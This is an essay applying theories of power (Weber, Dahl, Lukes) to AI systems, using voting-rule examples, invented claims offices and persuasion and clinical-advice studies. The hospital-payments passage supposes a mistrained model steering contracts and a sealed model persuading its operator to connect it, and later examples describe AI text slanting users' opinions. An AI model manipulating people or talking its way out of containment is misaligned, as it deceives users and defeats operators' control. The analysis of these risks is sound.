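# Relational and Structural Theories of Power Applied to Advanced AI

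## What does it mean to call power a relation rather than an attribute?

Social scientists have never agreed on where power lies. People usually speak of it as a possession, something a country or a company has a lot or a little of. Relational theories hold that power exists only between parties, so one party can be powerful only with respect to another. Structural theories focus on the rules, markets and institutions that place some parties above others. Scholars developed both kinds of theory to explain governments, firms and voters. Applied to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the theories raise the practical question of whether an AI system is powerful because of what it can do or because of the position people have given it.

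A voting rule from 1958 illustrates the difference between power as a relation and power as an attribute. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had six member states, whose ministers voted in a Council. Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Where the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive body, a measure needed twelve of the seventeen votes to pass.

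Luxembourg's vote could change a result only if the other yes votes came to exactly eleven. That was impossible, because the other five states held 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, and even numbers never add up to an odd one. Belgium had only one more vote than Luxembourg, yet it decided the outcome in six of the 32 ways in which the other five states could divide into yes and no.

The treaty also gave Luxembourg a vote that could never affect the outcome when it set the voting rules for the European Social Fund's budget. These used a different scale, with weights of 32, 32, 20, 8, 7 and 1, and 67 votes needed to pass. Luxembourg's single vote could matter only if the other countries' votes in favour totalled exactly 66, and no combination of their weights gives that total.

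So Luxembourg had a resource, a valid vote, but no voting power. If the Council's threshold rose from twelve to thirteen and every state kept the same number of votes, Luxembourg would decide the outcome in four of the 32 cases, even though nothing about Luxembourg itself had changed.

Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, argues that the textbook account is incomplete when it ends with Luxembourg's vote being powerless. Where the treaty did not require a Commission proposal, the twelve votes had to come from at least four states. Germany, France and Italy had twelve votes between them but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. Every state also had a veto until the end of 1965. Mayer then considers the case in which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg decide by majority among themselves and cast their five votes together. Luxembourg is then decisive as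 often as either partner, in six of 32 cases. The model assumes that the three voted as a bloc, which is reasonable because they had been building a customs union since the 1940s and the treaty made room for it. These corrections undermine the claim that Luxembourg was powerless, but they make it a better example of power as a relation, because whether the same vote carried any power depended on the procedure and Luxembourg's allies.

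### Power to and power over

The word "power" has two senses that are easy to confuse. *Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they affect anyone else, as when a carpenter builds a table. *Power over* is a relation in which one party can change what another does, considers or wants, as an employer can with an employee. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), treated *power to* as the primary sense because the word comes from the French and Latin verbs for being able.

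The classic definition of "power over" comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922). *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* defines power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can get its way even when others resist, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Because power is a probability, it comes in degrees, and a party can have it without using it. Because it holds within a relationship, the statement "A is powerful" is incomplete without saying over whom.

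Weber's definition leaves the basis of power open. He adds that any quality of a person, such as a wrestler's strength, and any combination of circumstances, such as those that give a customs officer authority, may put someone in a position to impose his will. What power is and what it rests on are therefore separate questions. Someone can accept that an AI system's power is always a relation to particular people and still think that the system's own skill, rather than its position, explains nearly all of it.

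Weber found the concept of power too broad to be of much use and preferred a narrower one, *Herrschaft*, the probability that people will obey a command. He gave the example of a large bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel. The large bank has power over them, but it has authority only if they obey its orders because the orders come from it. Similarly, staff may give way to an AI system because they cannot do their work without it, or they may follow its decisions because a rule tells them to.

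Theorists still disagree about whether "power over" or "power to" comes first. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) describes two camps, one that reduces all social power to power over others and one that starts from the power to effect outcomes. Pamela Pansardi, as summarised in *Conversation analysis and power*, holds that both are relational, because getting a result in society generally means changing somebody else's incentives. The Luxembourg example supports her view for a large class of cases, since the power to get a proposal through the Council depended entirely on how others voted, although the carpenter alone in a workshop looks like a counterexample to any claim that all "power to" is social. "Power to" is therefore not a synonym for a party's own skill. For example, a bank clerk with the power to move a million euros loses it when the bank cancels the clerk's password.

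### Four places to look for power

If power rests on something, where is that something? The theories give four answers, and the Council of 1958 can illustrate all of them.

One way to judge a party's power is to look at its attributes, such as money, weapons, intelligence or votes. Thomas Hobbes had this in mind when he described power as a person's "present means" to some future good. This approach is attractive because one can count such things before any conflict begins. But it wrongly implies that Luxembourg, with one seventeenth of the votes, had roughly one seventeenth of the power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as something people hold in larger or smaller amounts. She thought of it as a relation that exists only in action. Her restriction to action goes further than Weber, whose definition allows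 for power that nobody is currently using.

One can instead treat power as a relation between two parties. Weber takes this view, as does the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who tried to make such relations measurable. On this view, a person's power depends on whom it is over. A minister may have power over one colleague, who needs a favour, and none over another. Young criticised this view too, arguing that anyone who studies pairs one at a time tends to overlook the institutions around them.

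Those institutions are the third candidate. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, describes social structures as, roughly, networks of roles, relationships, incentives and norms that reliably pattern what happens to people. Article 148 was a small example. Its voting rule worked against Luxembourg at every vote, without any minister having to act against it. Whether structures themselves have power is disputed. Lazar thinks they don't, because he reserves the word for a relation between agents. He says instead that structures give some agents power over others, as American law and policing give White Americans power over Black Americans. The choice of wording matters little as long as the explanation includes the structure.

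Finally, power may come from a position in a network, that is, from who is connected to whom. Weber mentions a Bedouin chief who levies payments on the caravans that pass his stronghold. He tells the story to make a different point, about control over people who belong to no common group, but it fits. A chief with the same men and no caravan route would collect nothing. (The men matter as well. Weber notes that the chief needs a following to do the compelling, so the route alone would not feed him.)

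Mayer applies to the Council a network measure that gives credit to the conversations through which a majority forms. Suppose Luxembourg, France, Germany and Belgium already agree, which makes eleven votes, and Luxembourg then brings in the Netherlands. The link between Luxembourg and the Netherlands completes the majority, and each of the two gets half the credit. If every pair of states is in contact, Luxembourg scores about 0.10 and Germany about 0.20. Luxembourg's score comes partly from the way the measure works, because under that condition the formula gives a positive score even to a voter whose vote never counts (unless one member can decide everything alone). The crisis of 1965 and 1966 is better evidence that Luxembourg acted as a go-between. France boycotted the Council, and Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the talks going and proposed the compromise that ended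 them.

The four answers overlap. A network is a piece of social structure that one can draw, and a party's attributes often explain how it got its place in a network. But an observer would look for evidence in different places depending on the answer, and with AI systems the difference is large.

### Ability, position and embeddedness in an AI system

An AI system's *intrinsic ability*, or "ability" for short, is what it can do given its weights and computing resources, regardless of its setting. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the system responds. The definition includes computing resources because a system with more of them can often do more.

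*Position* is the access, authority, trust and dependence a system has in a particular setting. Access means the accounts, files and machines it can reach. Authority means people or other programs act on its decisions because the rules say so. Trust means they act on its output without checking it. Dependence is how much one party needs what another supplies, given the alternatives. As a rule of thumb, a system's abilities are whatever would carry over if it were copied to another site with the same computing budget, and its position is whatever would not.

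*Embeddedness* is the degree to which other people's activities depend on a system. It usually takes time to build. A manager can give a system access to the accounts in an afternoon, but hardly anyone relies on it that day. A year later, the staff who used to do the job may have left, and three other departments may have arranged their work around the system's output. The system's permissions haven't changed, but switching it off would now be far more disruptive.

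Lazar illustrates how much the setting can contribute to an actor's power. He asks how substantial an influence is, how much of a person's life it covers, and how many people it reaches. In an evenly divided electorate, an actor that can shift each voter's choice by a fraction of a per cent has next to no power over any single voter, but may still decide the election. The actor needs an enormous audience to do this, but not great persuasive skill.

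The *swap test* is a thought experiment for separating the effect of a system's attributes on power from the effect of its position. As in a controlled comparison, we imagine putting a different system in the same position, then putting the original system in a different position, and consider which change alters the power. The test is not an established method of measurement.

Suppose a group of hospitals puts a weak language model in charge of approving payments. When an invoice for dialysis filters arrives, the model checks it against the order and the contract, and the hospitals pay only if the model approves. Elsewhere, a much stronger model runs on a machine with no network connection, and nobody acts on anything it writes. The weak model has more power over the company that sells the filters. The company will learn what sort of invoice gets approved and write its invoices accordingly.

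If the strong model takes over the payments office, the company still waits for approval and adapts its invoices, so a good part of the power was there before the strong model arrived. Some of the power is new, because the strong model may notice a forged contract that the weak one would have passed or, if something has gone wrong with its training, find a way of steering contracts that the weak one would have missed. If the weak model is then moved to the sealed machine, its power over the company drops to zero without any change to its weights.

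The model's power depends heavily on the details of its position. It has little power if a clerk can overrule it with one click, but more if overruling it takes a committee and two weeks, because the filters may run out before then.

The test also has a weakness, because it stipulates each model's position, and outside a thought experiment ability and position are seldom so separate. The hospitals presumably chose a model that could read an invoice. A model that approved payments at random would hold up suppliers for a few days, and then the finance director would remove it. The strong model might persuade its operator to connect it, and those who think ability ultimately matters start their argument from that possibility.

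The answer affects where to look for danger. If power lies mainly in ability, it makes sense to test what new models can do before anyone uses them, and to set the strictest rules for the most capable ones. If it lies mainly in position, it makes sense to track deployment and dependence, including which systems can move money or change records, who can overrule them, and how long a hospital could manage without them. Inspectors who looked only at test scores would approve the payments model because it is weak, while inspectors who looked only at deployments would overlook the sealed machine, even though a single decision to connect it could make it dangerous.

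Another possibility is that ability and position multiply. Suppose, crudely, that a system's ability is scored as *a* and its position as *p*. If power were the sum *a + p*, a given improvement in ability would add the same amount of power everywhere. If it were the product *a × p*, the same improvement would add no power on the sealed machine and a lot in the payments office. It would then make no sense to ask in general whether ability or position matters more, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a field's area comes from its length or its width. Telling a sum from a product requires observing both weak and strong systems in both weak and strong positions. The hospital example cannot distinguish the two because its sealed machine has a position of zero by construction.

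## How can one AI system's power over a decision be measured?

Comparing the power of weak and strong systems in weak and strong positions requires a numerical measure. The best-known proposal, from Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), is that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl imagines a man on a street corner who commands all drivers, under his breath, to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say that he has power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he makes all traffic turn at a junction where most of it would have gone straight ahead.

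### Dahl's measure

Dahl thought a bare statement such as "the president has power over Congress" was true but not very useful. To describe the power of an actor A over another actor B, he wanted four more pieces of information. The *base* is the resources A can exploit, such as the president's veto, the jobs he can hand out, or his charm. The *means* are what A does with those resources, such as threatening a veto. The *scope* is the set of responses A can get from B, such as passing a bill or holding a hearing. The *amount* is how much A's action changes the probability of the response.

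Dahl wrote the amount as M, from *Macht*, the German word for power:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does x if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does x if A does not. In one of Dahl's examples, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a son always responds to his father's requests to stay home and mow the lawn by going swimming.

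The philosopher Brian Barry later named the two parts of this calculation. *Power and Luck* (2012) recounts that he called the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase from trying "decisiveness". An AI system whose recommendations match what the staff would have done anyway is lucky rather than powerful. Barry also held that power grows with the amount of opposition an actor can overcome, so he would have given little weight to a high M among compliant staff.

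Like Weber's definition, M does not show where power comes from. Two presidents could have the same M, one because of the veto, which belongs to the office, and the other because of his charm. Separating ability from position requires running the swap test and measuring M after each change. Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, mainly to keep the subject manageable. But the formula needs only an act and a response, so it can be applied to an AI system without deciding whether the system is an agent.

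### The senator who follows the majority

Dahl, with March and Nasatir, tested the idea on 34 US senators who served continuously from 1946 to 1954. They wanted to know how much a senator's efforts changed a bill's chances of passing, but they had no record of who had lobbied for what, so they used the senators' recorded votes. They compared senators in pairs. In the usual case, they ranked Senator George above Senator Knowland if a bill was more likely to pass with George in favour and Knowland against than the other way round.

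The rankings depended on the subject. George ranked high on both foreign policy and taxes, while Byrd ranked high on taxes and low on foreign policy, and Green the reverse. In Dahl's tables, five of the six senators with at least five years on the Finance Committee were among the twelve with high influence on taxes. This looks like evidence that influence came from position, in this case a committee seat, but parties may give such seats to able senators, who might have been influential without them.

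Dahl saw a worse problem, which he called the chameleon. Suppose a senator takes no position on anything, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. If he always guesses correctly, he gets the highest rank, even though the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. Observing what senators did before the vote would solve this problem, but Dahl doubted that there would ever be many such observations.

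An AI system can easily agree with people's decisions without influencing them. A model trained on ten years of an office's decisions, for example, might agree with the staff 95% of the time and change nothing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports one study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The studies differ in other ways too, but only the 7% figure measures how often people changed their predictions.

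Researchers can measure how much AI advice changes people's decisions in two ways, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both. They can record decisions before giving the advice and count how often people who disagreed with it switch, or they can compare people who got the advice with a control group. *Beyond AI advice* scores a case as zero when people move away from the recommendation, so its figures cannot show the negative power that Dahl allowed for.

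AI systems are easier to study than senators in one respect, because an experimenter can show different people different recommendations on the same case. Dahl couldn't ask Senator George to oppose a random half of all bills. Varying the recommendations for real patients or claimants would hurt some of them, so many of the experiments use invented cases.

Dahl later studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, where every adult could vote but wealth, knowledge and access to officials were unequal. *Who Governs?* (1961) finds many groups competing for influence there. His critics replied that studying decisions misses control of the agenda, although the formula allows x to be "puts the question to a vote".

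### Two claims offices

The numbers in this example are invented. An insurer uses the same AI system in two offices. In office 1, staff have four minutes per claim and must explain in writing any departure from the AI's recommendation. In office 2, staff read the file and form a view before they see the AI's recommendation. The insurer then tries a stronger model in office 2.

| | Probability of approval if the AI recommends it | Probability if it does not | Power (M) |
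|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1, original model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Office 2, original model | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Office 2, stronger model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Moving the original model from office 2 to office 1 raises its power by 0.55. If the two offices handle similar claims, the whole difference comes from the setting, because the model's weights are the same in both. Replacing the original model in office 2 with the stronger one raises power by 0.05, which comes from the difference in ability.

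In this example, position has eleven times the effect of ability, but only because of the numbers chosen. The result would reverse if the two offices had similar routines and the two models differed more in ability. The example shows how to separate the two effects in a given case, but not which is larger in general.

It also lacks a fourth measurement, of the stronger model in office 1. If ability and position add up, the stronger model should have a power of 0.65 there. If they multiply, power should double to 1.20, as it doubled in office 2. But M cannot exceed 0.70 in office 1, because staff there already approve 30% of claims that the AI does not recommend. When staff already follow a system's recommendations nearly every time, greater ability can raise M only slightly, and an evaluator could mistake that ceiling for evidence that ability doesn't matter.

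The phrase "if it does not" leaves a further choice, because the AI might recommend rejection or might say nothing. Dahl's senators could likewise work for a bill, work against it or do nothing, and he compared each of the first two with doing nothing. Suppose that office 1 would approve 0.50 of its claims with no AI and 0.30 when the AI recommends rejection. Then a recommendation to approve raises the approval rate by 0.40, a recommendation to reject lowers it by 0.20, and the 0.60 is the sum of the two amounts.

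Some formal measures of power leave out ability. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares five definitions, including Shapley and Shubik's index. This index measures how often a given committee member's support completes the majority, across every order in which the members could come to support a proposal. Two members with equal votes get the same score, even if one is more persuasive. The index would suit an AI system with a formal vote, but most AI systems only advise.

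### Measurements with real systems

Persuasion experiments come close to testing ability alone. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic, which shows how far ratings move without persuasion.

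| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

These are average changes in attitude, whereas Dahl's formula uses probabilities of a response. Another result is closer to the formula. Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

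The human and AI persuaders held the same position. They used the same chat window, addressed the same kind of audience, and had no authority over the participants. So the AI's lead must come from something about the AI, and much of it seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the AI held to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

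Speed counts as ability, since it would carry over to another site with the same computing budget. But the slower AI lost its lead because of a rule about how it could use the chat, so even here the effect of the ability depended on the setting. The setting also provided an audience that was paid to give its attention, typically for 14 minutes. The effects also shrank over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

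A capable AI system can have little influence over the professionals it advises, who have their own expertise and some responsibility for the result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access would have done much better by copying its answers. The trial varied access, which is part of position, and kept the same model. That model is now old, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have training in AI or when the model is part of a shared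 diagnostic routine.

The opposite can happen too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made its first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment varied the suggestions but kept the readers' belief about their source the same. No real system produced the suggestions, so the influence came from trust. Outside a laboratory, though, a system would normally need some ability to get its first ten answers right.

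More recent experiments have varied the quality of the advice without changing its position. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI system wrongly advised against good treatment plans, and the share of participants choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In Dahl's terms, that drop gives the system a power of 0.114 to steer people away from the plans. The size of the shift did not differ significantly between good and bad advice, though a small experiment can easily miss a difference. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult ChatGPT on invented cases. About 70% did so whether or not the researchers had planted errors in its answers, and those who got the flawed answers scored lower.

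M measures how much people change, whether for better or worse. Better advice raises M only if people can tell that it is better. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive to the general public.

The same system can also have more influence in one setting than in another. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI system's estimate and then gave a final answer. Researchers often measure this influence with the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person's answer moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who starts at 40, sees 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. The experts averaged 0.51, and the AI's estimate influenced them more under time pressure. But not every change in setting matters. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites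 an experiment in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as AI, yet relied on it just as much.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports a Swiss field trial that came close to half a swap test. From January 2020 to June 2023, a computer randomly gave each refugee's case either an algorithm's placement recommendation or one of the existing kind. Nobody learned which kind a case had received, so position was the same for both. The trial found that the algorithm improved employment. This is evidence of power to bring about an outcome, which is different from how much the algorithm changed the officers' decisions.

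Laboratory figures may also overstate the influence of a system that people are free to ignore. In Nava's pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers, only about 65% of those with access used it, and use declined over time. Dahl held that A can have power over B only if the two are connected, so the chatbot had no direct power over the work of caseworkers who never opened it.

### Expectations, scopes and costs

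People often act on what they expect someone to want before that person has done anything. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Dahl's measure leaves this out because it requires A to act before B responds. Suppose staff in office 1 learn that the AI always rejects handwritten receipts and start telling customers not to send them. The AI then never sees claims with handwritten receipts, so a study of only the claims it reviews would miss this part of its power.

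Jack Nagel defined power as a causal link between A's preferences and the outcome, so A can have power without acting. For an AI system, the preference can be whatever people expect it to approve. The insurer could tell some offices that the AI accepts handwritten receipts and others that it rejects them, then count how many claims with handwritten receipts arrive from each group. The result is still a difference between two probabilities, but measuring it requires looking at everyone who might have sent a claim.

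A second objection is that power over different things cannot be compared. Dahl could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought there was no way to say whether he or the police had more power. Similarly, an AI system that shifts 10,000 small claims by 0.05 each changes about 500 decisions, and one that shifts 100 disability claims by 0.60 each changes about 60. The formula provides no way to work out how many small claims equal one disability pension. Dahl replied that which responses count as comparable has to depend on the purpose of the study. This works well enough for an insurer comparing two models on the same claims, but it means that M cannot be used to identify the most powerful AI system in the world.

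The economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* that a measure based only on changes in B's behaviour is incomplete. It should also include what it costs A to exert influence and what it would cost B to refuse. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, whereas an AI system can hold many conversations at once, so even with a modest M, its operators could influence far more people. The difficulty of refusing matters in the claims offices, as it did with the hospitals' payments model. Two offices might both have an M of 0.60 even though staff in one can overrule the AI far more easily. Reporting Harsanyi's costs alongside M would show which office could more easily stop following the AI if it started making mistakes.

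## Can an AI system have power where there is no visible conflict?

Dahl found that New Haven's Citizens Action Commission never initiated a proposal or vetoed one from the mayor, and he took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. Dahl himself had noted how good the mayor was at guessing what it would support. A list of decisions cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody visibly disagrees in either case.

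The insurer's AI system raises the same puzzle. If customers have stopped sending the handwritten receipts it would reject, its records will contain no rejections.

### Keeping issues off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz accepted that A has power when A takes part in decisions that affect B, but added that A also has power when A helps maintain values and procedures that keep awkward issues from coming up. This second face of power is agenda control, meaning influence over which questions and options come up for decision. They borrowed the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who held that every political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others.

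In later work, they call an act of this kind a *nondecision*, a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. A nondecision can take effect at several stages. Tenants who want rent control may not dare to ask for it, or may complain only to one another. If they do ask, the chair of the housing committee can leave the item off the agenda. If the council passes the measure anyway, officials can fail to enforce it.

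Bachrach and Baratz still required evidence of conflict, so an investigator had to find people with a grievance, though the grievance need not have reached the political system. If everyone seemed content, the investigator had to presume that they agreed with the way things were. They thought that perhaps only a philosopher could analyse whether somebody had engineered that agreement.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the term "nondecision" mixes up covert control and a general bias in the system. With AI the two are easy to confuse because they can look the same to the user. A chatbot may never mention tenants' unions because its operator told it not to, or because its training text rarely mentioned them, in which case no one decided on the omission.

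### Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to document power of this kind is Matthew Crenson's 1971 book on air pollution in American cities. The sociologist Steven Lukes made it the main example in a 1974 essay, now the first chapter of his book *Power*. Lukes (2021) recounts that Crenson compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did so only in 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies.

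Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep people from raising the issue of air pollution, because they expected the company to object. When activists eventually raised it, executives agreed that air pollution was terrible and then did nothing for or against a law. One activist later wished there had been a fight, because then something might have been accomplished.

Gary had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had none when it passed its law, so party politics could also explain Gary's delay. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The pollution issue tended to make less progress where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, but they helped it where industry had that reputation. If that pattern held in Gary, the party should have helped the issue, which makes US Steel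 the better explanation for the delay.

The claim that US Steel did all this without acting is less well supported. Crenson wrote that the company "seldom intervened directly", which leaves room for occasional intervention. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, a local air pollution official, who said in 1969 that a company could sometimes keep the rules from being enforced just by calling a councilman and mentioning that it could move its operation. Weigand was speaking seven years after Gary passed its law, and not about US Steel in particular. Still, an occasional phone call could maintain a company's reputation while leaving little evidence for researchers.

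By the swap test, most of US Steel's power came from its position. Another company that had built Gary and employed much of the city would probably have caused similar caution. If US Steel had been one of several employers in East Chicago, its silence would have had less effect.

An AI system could deter people from acting in the same way. Suppose a rumour spreads that a hiring system rejects anyone with a two-year gap in their career. People with such gaps may give up applying if every employer in town uses that system, but they can apply elsewhere if employers use different ones. The rumour doesn't have to be true, so the system could have this power even if it can't detect career gaps. A researcher could look for the effect by comparing towns, as Crenson did.

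### Shaping what people want

Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz's account of power was incomplete. He argued that the bias of a system can persist through habit and the influence of institutions, without anyone choosing it. People may also lack grievances because someone has shaped what they believe and want. Lukes considered this the most effective use of power, because it prevents conflict from arising. Control of information, the mass media and upbringing can all shape people this way, without anything as extreme as brainwashing.

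Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. In the first, one side wins an open disagreement. In the second, someone controls what people get to disagree about. In the third, someone shapes people's beliefs and wants so that no disagreement appears.

Lukes also said that a researcher must justify a counterfactual claim about what B would have thought or done without A's influence, and identify a mechanism by which A made the difference. The counterfactual is easy to justify in an open conflict, because if A forced B to act against B's wishes, B would presumably have done otherwise without A. In Gary, Crenson had to construct it. He assumed that people would rather not be poisoned, and he could compare Gary with East Chicago, where similar people lived in a city that no single company dominated. Lukes added the condition that clean air would not mean losing their jobs, and Weigand's remark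 suggests that some companies wanted people to fear that it would.

Lukes also noticed a case that Dahl's measure misses. Two causes may each be enough to change what B does, so that removing either one alone makes no difference. Suppose a bank runs two fraud filters, either of which can block a payment, and both would block Maria's transfer. Switching off one leaves the transfer blocked, so Dahl's M is zero for each filter, although together they stopped the payment. An auditor who tested the filters one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affected the transfer.

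### A queue, a shortlist and a draft

Lukes attributes power only to people and groups, but his three dimensions can still help locate the effects of an AI system. The next three examples and their numbers are invented.

A city receives 400 housing complaints a week, and its inspectors have time for 60. An AI system ranks the complaints, the inspectors start at the top, and any complaint they don't reach by Friday lapses. If the order were random, each complaint would have a 15% chance of a visit. The ranking can raise that chance to 100% or cut it to zero. This is the open kind of power that Dahl studied if tenants and landlords know about the ranking and fight over it, but it is agenda control if complaints about mould are always ranked at the bottom and nobody notices.

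To establish the system's power, the city could rank a random share of each week's complaints by date instead and compare which kinds of complaint got a visit under each method. It would also have to track the complaints that lapsed. Even a clerk who sorted complaints alphabetically would leave 340 tenants without a visit, because the city has too few inspectors, but the ranking determines which tenants they are. Skill matters if someone wants to target a group, because a capable model could find every complaint about one landlord's buildings, even where the tenants didn't name him. If the city hired enough inspectors to make 400 visits, the ranking would affect only how long people waited.

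Suppose a hospital nurse asks an AI system for nursing homes with a free bed. There are nine, and the system shows three. The family picks one and is satisfied. To test whether the shortlist affects choices, the hospital could show a random half of families all nine. If 30% of those families chose a home that the shortlist would have left out, the shortlist was changing at least 30% of choices. The hospital would also have to check whether families who see only the shortlist find the missing homes some other way.

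Suppose a nurse relies on a list of nursing homes that an AI system compiles from a directory, and the system leaves out one home because it has no website. A stronger model reading the same directory would leave it out too, so the power comes mostly from the directory and from the nurse's reliance on the list. A long list could have a similar effect by burying one home among ninety. In a 2025 preface to his book, Lukes describes a political version of this, citing the advice of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to "flood the zone", which scatters people's attention. He also argues there that one dimension of power can strengthen another, as when people forced to accept limits on what they may say come to believe in those limits. Families who only see large nursing homes may likewise come to think of them as the normal choice.

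Opinions are harder to study. Suppose a resident uses an AI assistant to write a letter to the council about a proposed bypass. The assistant keeps suggesting sentences in favour of it. She accepts a few, sends the letter, and a week later finds that she supports the bypass.

An experiment on this would record people's opinions, then randomly give them an assistant that leans for the bypass, one that leans against it, or none. It would ask for their opinions again in a survey that seems unrelated. A difference in opinion between the two assisted groups would show that the suggestions had changed minds. To test whether the effect depends on people not noticing the slant, the researchers could warn a random half of the writers about it. They should also ask again months later, because most of the AI's effect on attitudes had faded by then in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.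 Those conversations were openly about the proposal, so they show that AI-written text can change opinions, but not that it can do so unnoticed.

Another group, who read the assistant's sentences in a leaflet instead of in their own letters, would help to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of where it appears. If the leaflet changed opinions as much as the assistant did, the wording would explain the effect. If only the assistant changed opinions, the effect would come from placing the sentences inside the participants' own letters.

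Bahrami (2025) argues that people governed with the help of AI are often unaware that they are being dominated, even as they supply the data. The paper offers a conceptual framework, described as an opening intervention, which gives a reason to test this claim experimentally but cannot replace the results of those experiments.

### A fourth face of power?

The discussion paper *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) argues that AI introduces a fourth face of power. It defines *pre-emptive power* as influence through anticipating what is likely to happen and shaping the outcome in advance. A system that only shapes the information, options and expectations people work with has "anticipatory influence". This becomes pre-emptive power when the system can also act on its forecasts, alone or with people, for example by putting resources and default settings in place and triggering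 a prepared response once certain conditions hold.

Much of this is agenda control with a new name. Tumin and Edelmann's examples include the order of cases in an investigator's queue and the patients a hospital dashboard marks as high-risk, which both work like the housing queue. Bachrach and Baratz already allowed that people can stifle demands before anyone voices them, and can do so without realising it. Tumin and Edelmann also stress speed, as with trading algorithms that reposition a portfolio in milliseconds. These trades are still decisions, though their speed leaves people less time to object.

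Suppose instead that a warehouse company's AI system predicts which workers are likely to start a union, and the company puts them on separate shifts before any two of them have discussed it. The workers have made no demand that could be kept off the agenda, and nobody's wants have changed. The company anticipates what the workers will do and acts first, whereas in Gary the people anticipated what US Steel would do and kept quiet.

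Lukes's third dimension of power can accommodate pre-emption, because it includes conflicts that someone has averted before they arose. Pre-emption therefore looks more like another mechanism than a fourth face of power. It is still worth distinguishing because it depends more on skill than the other mechanisms do. It may require predicting who will start a union, for example, whereas an alphabetical list is enough to shut people out of a queue.

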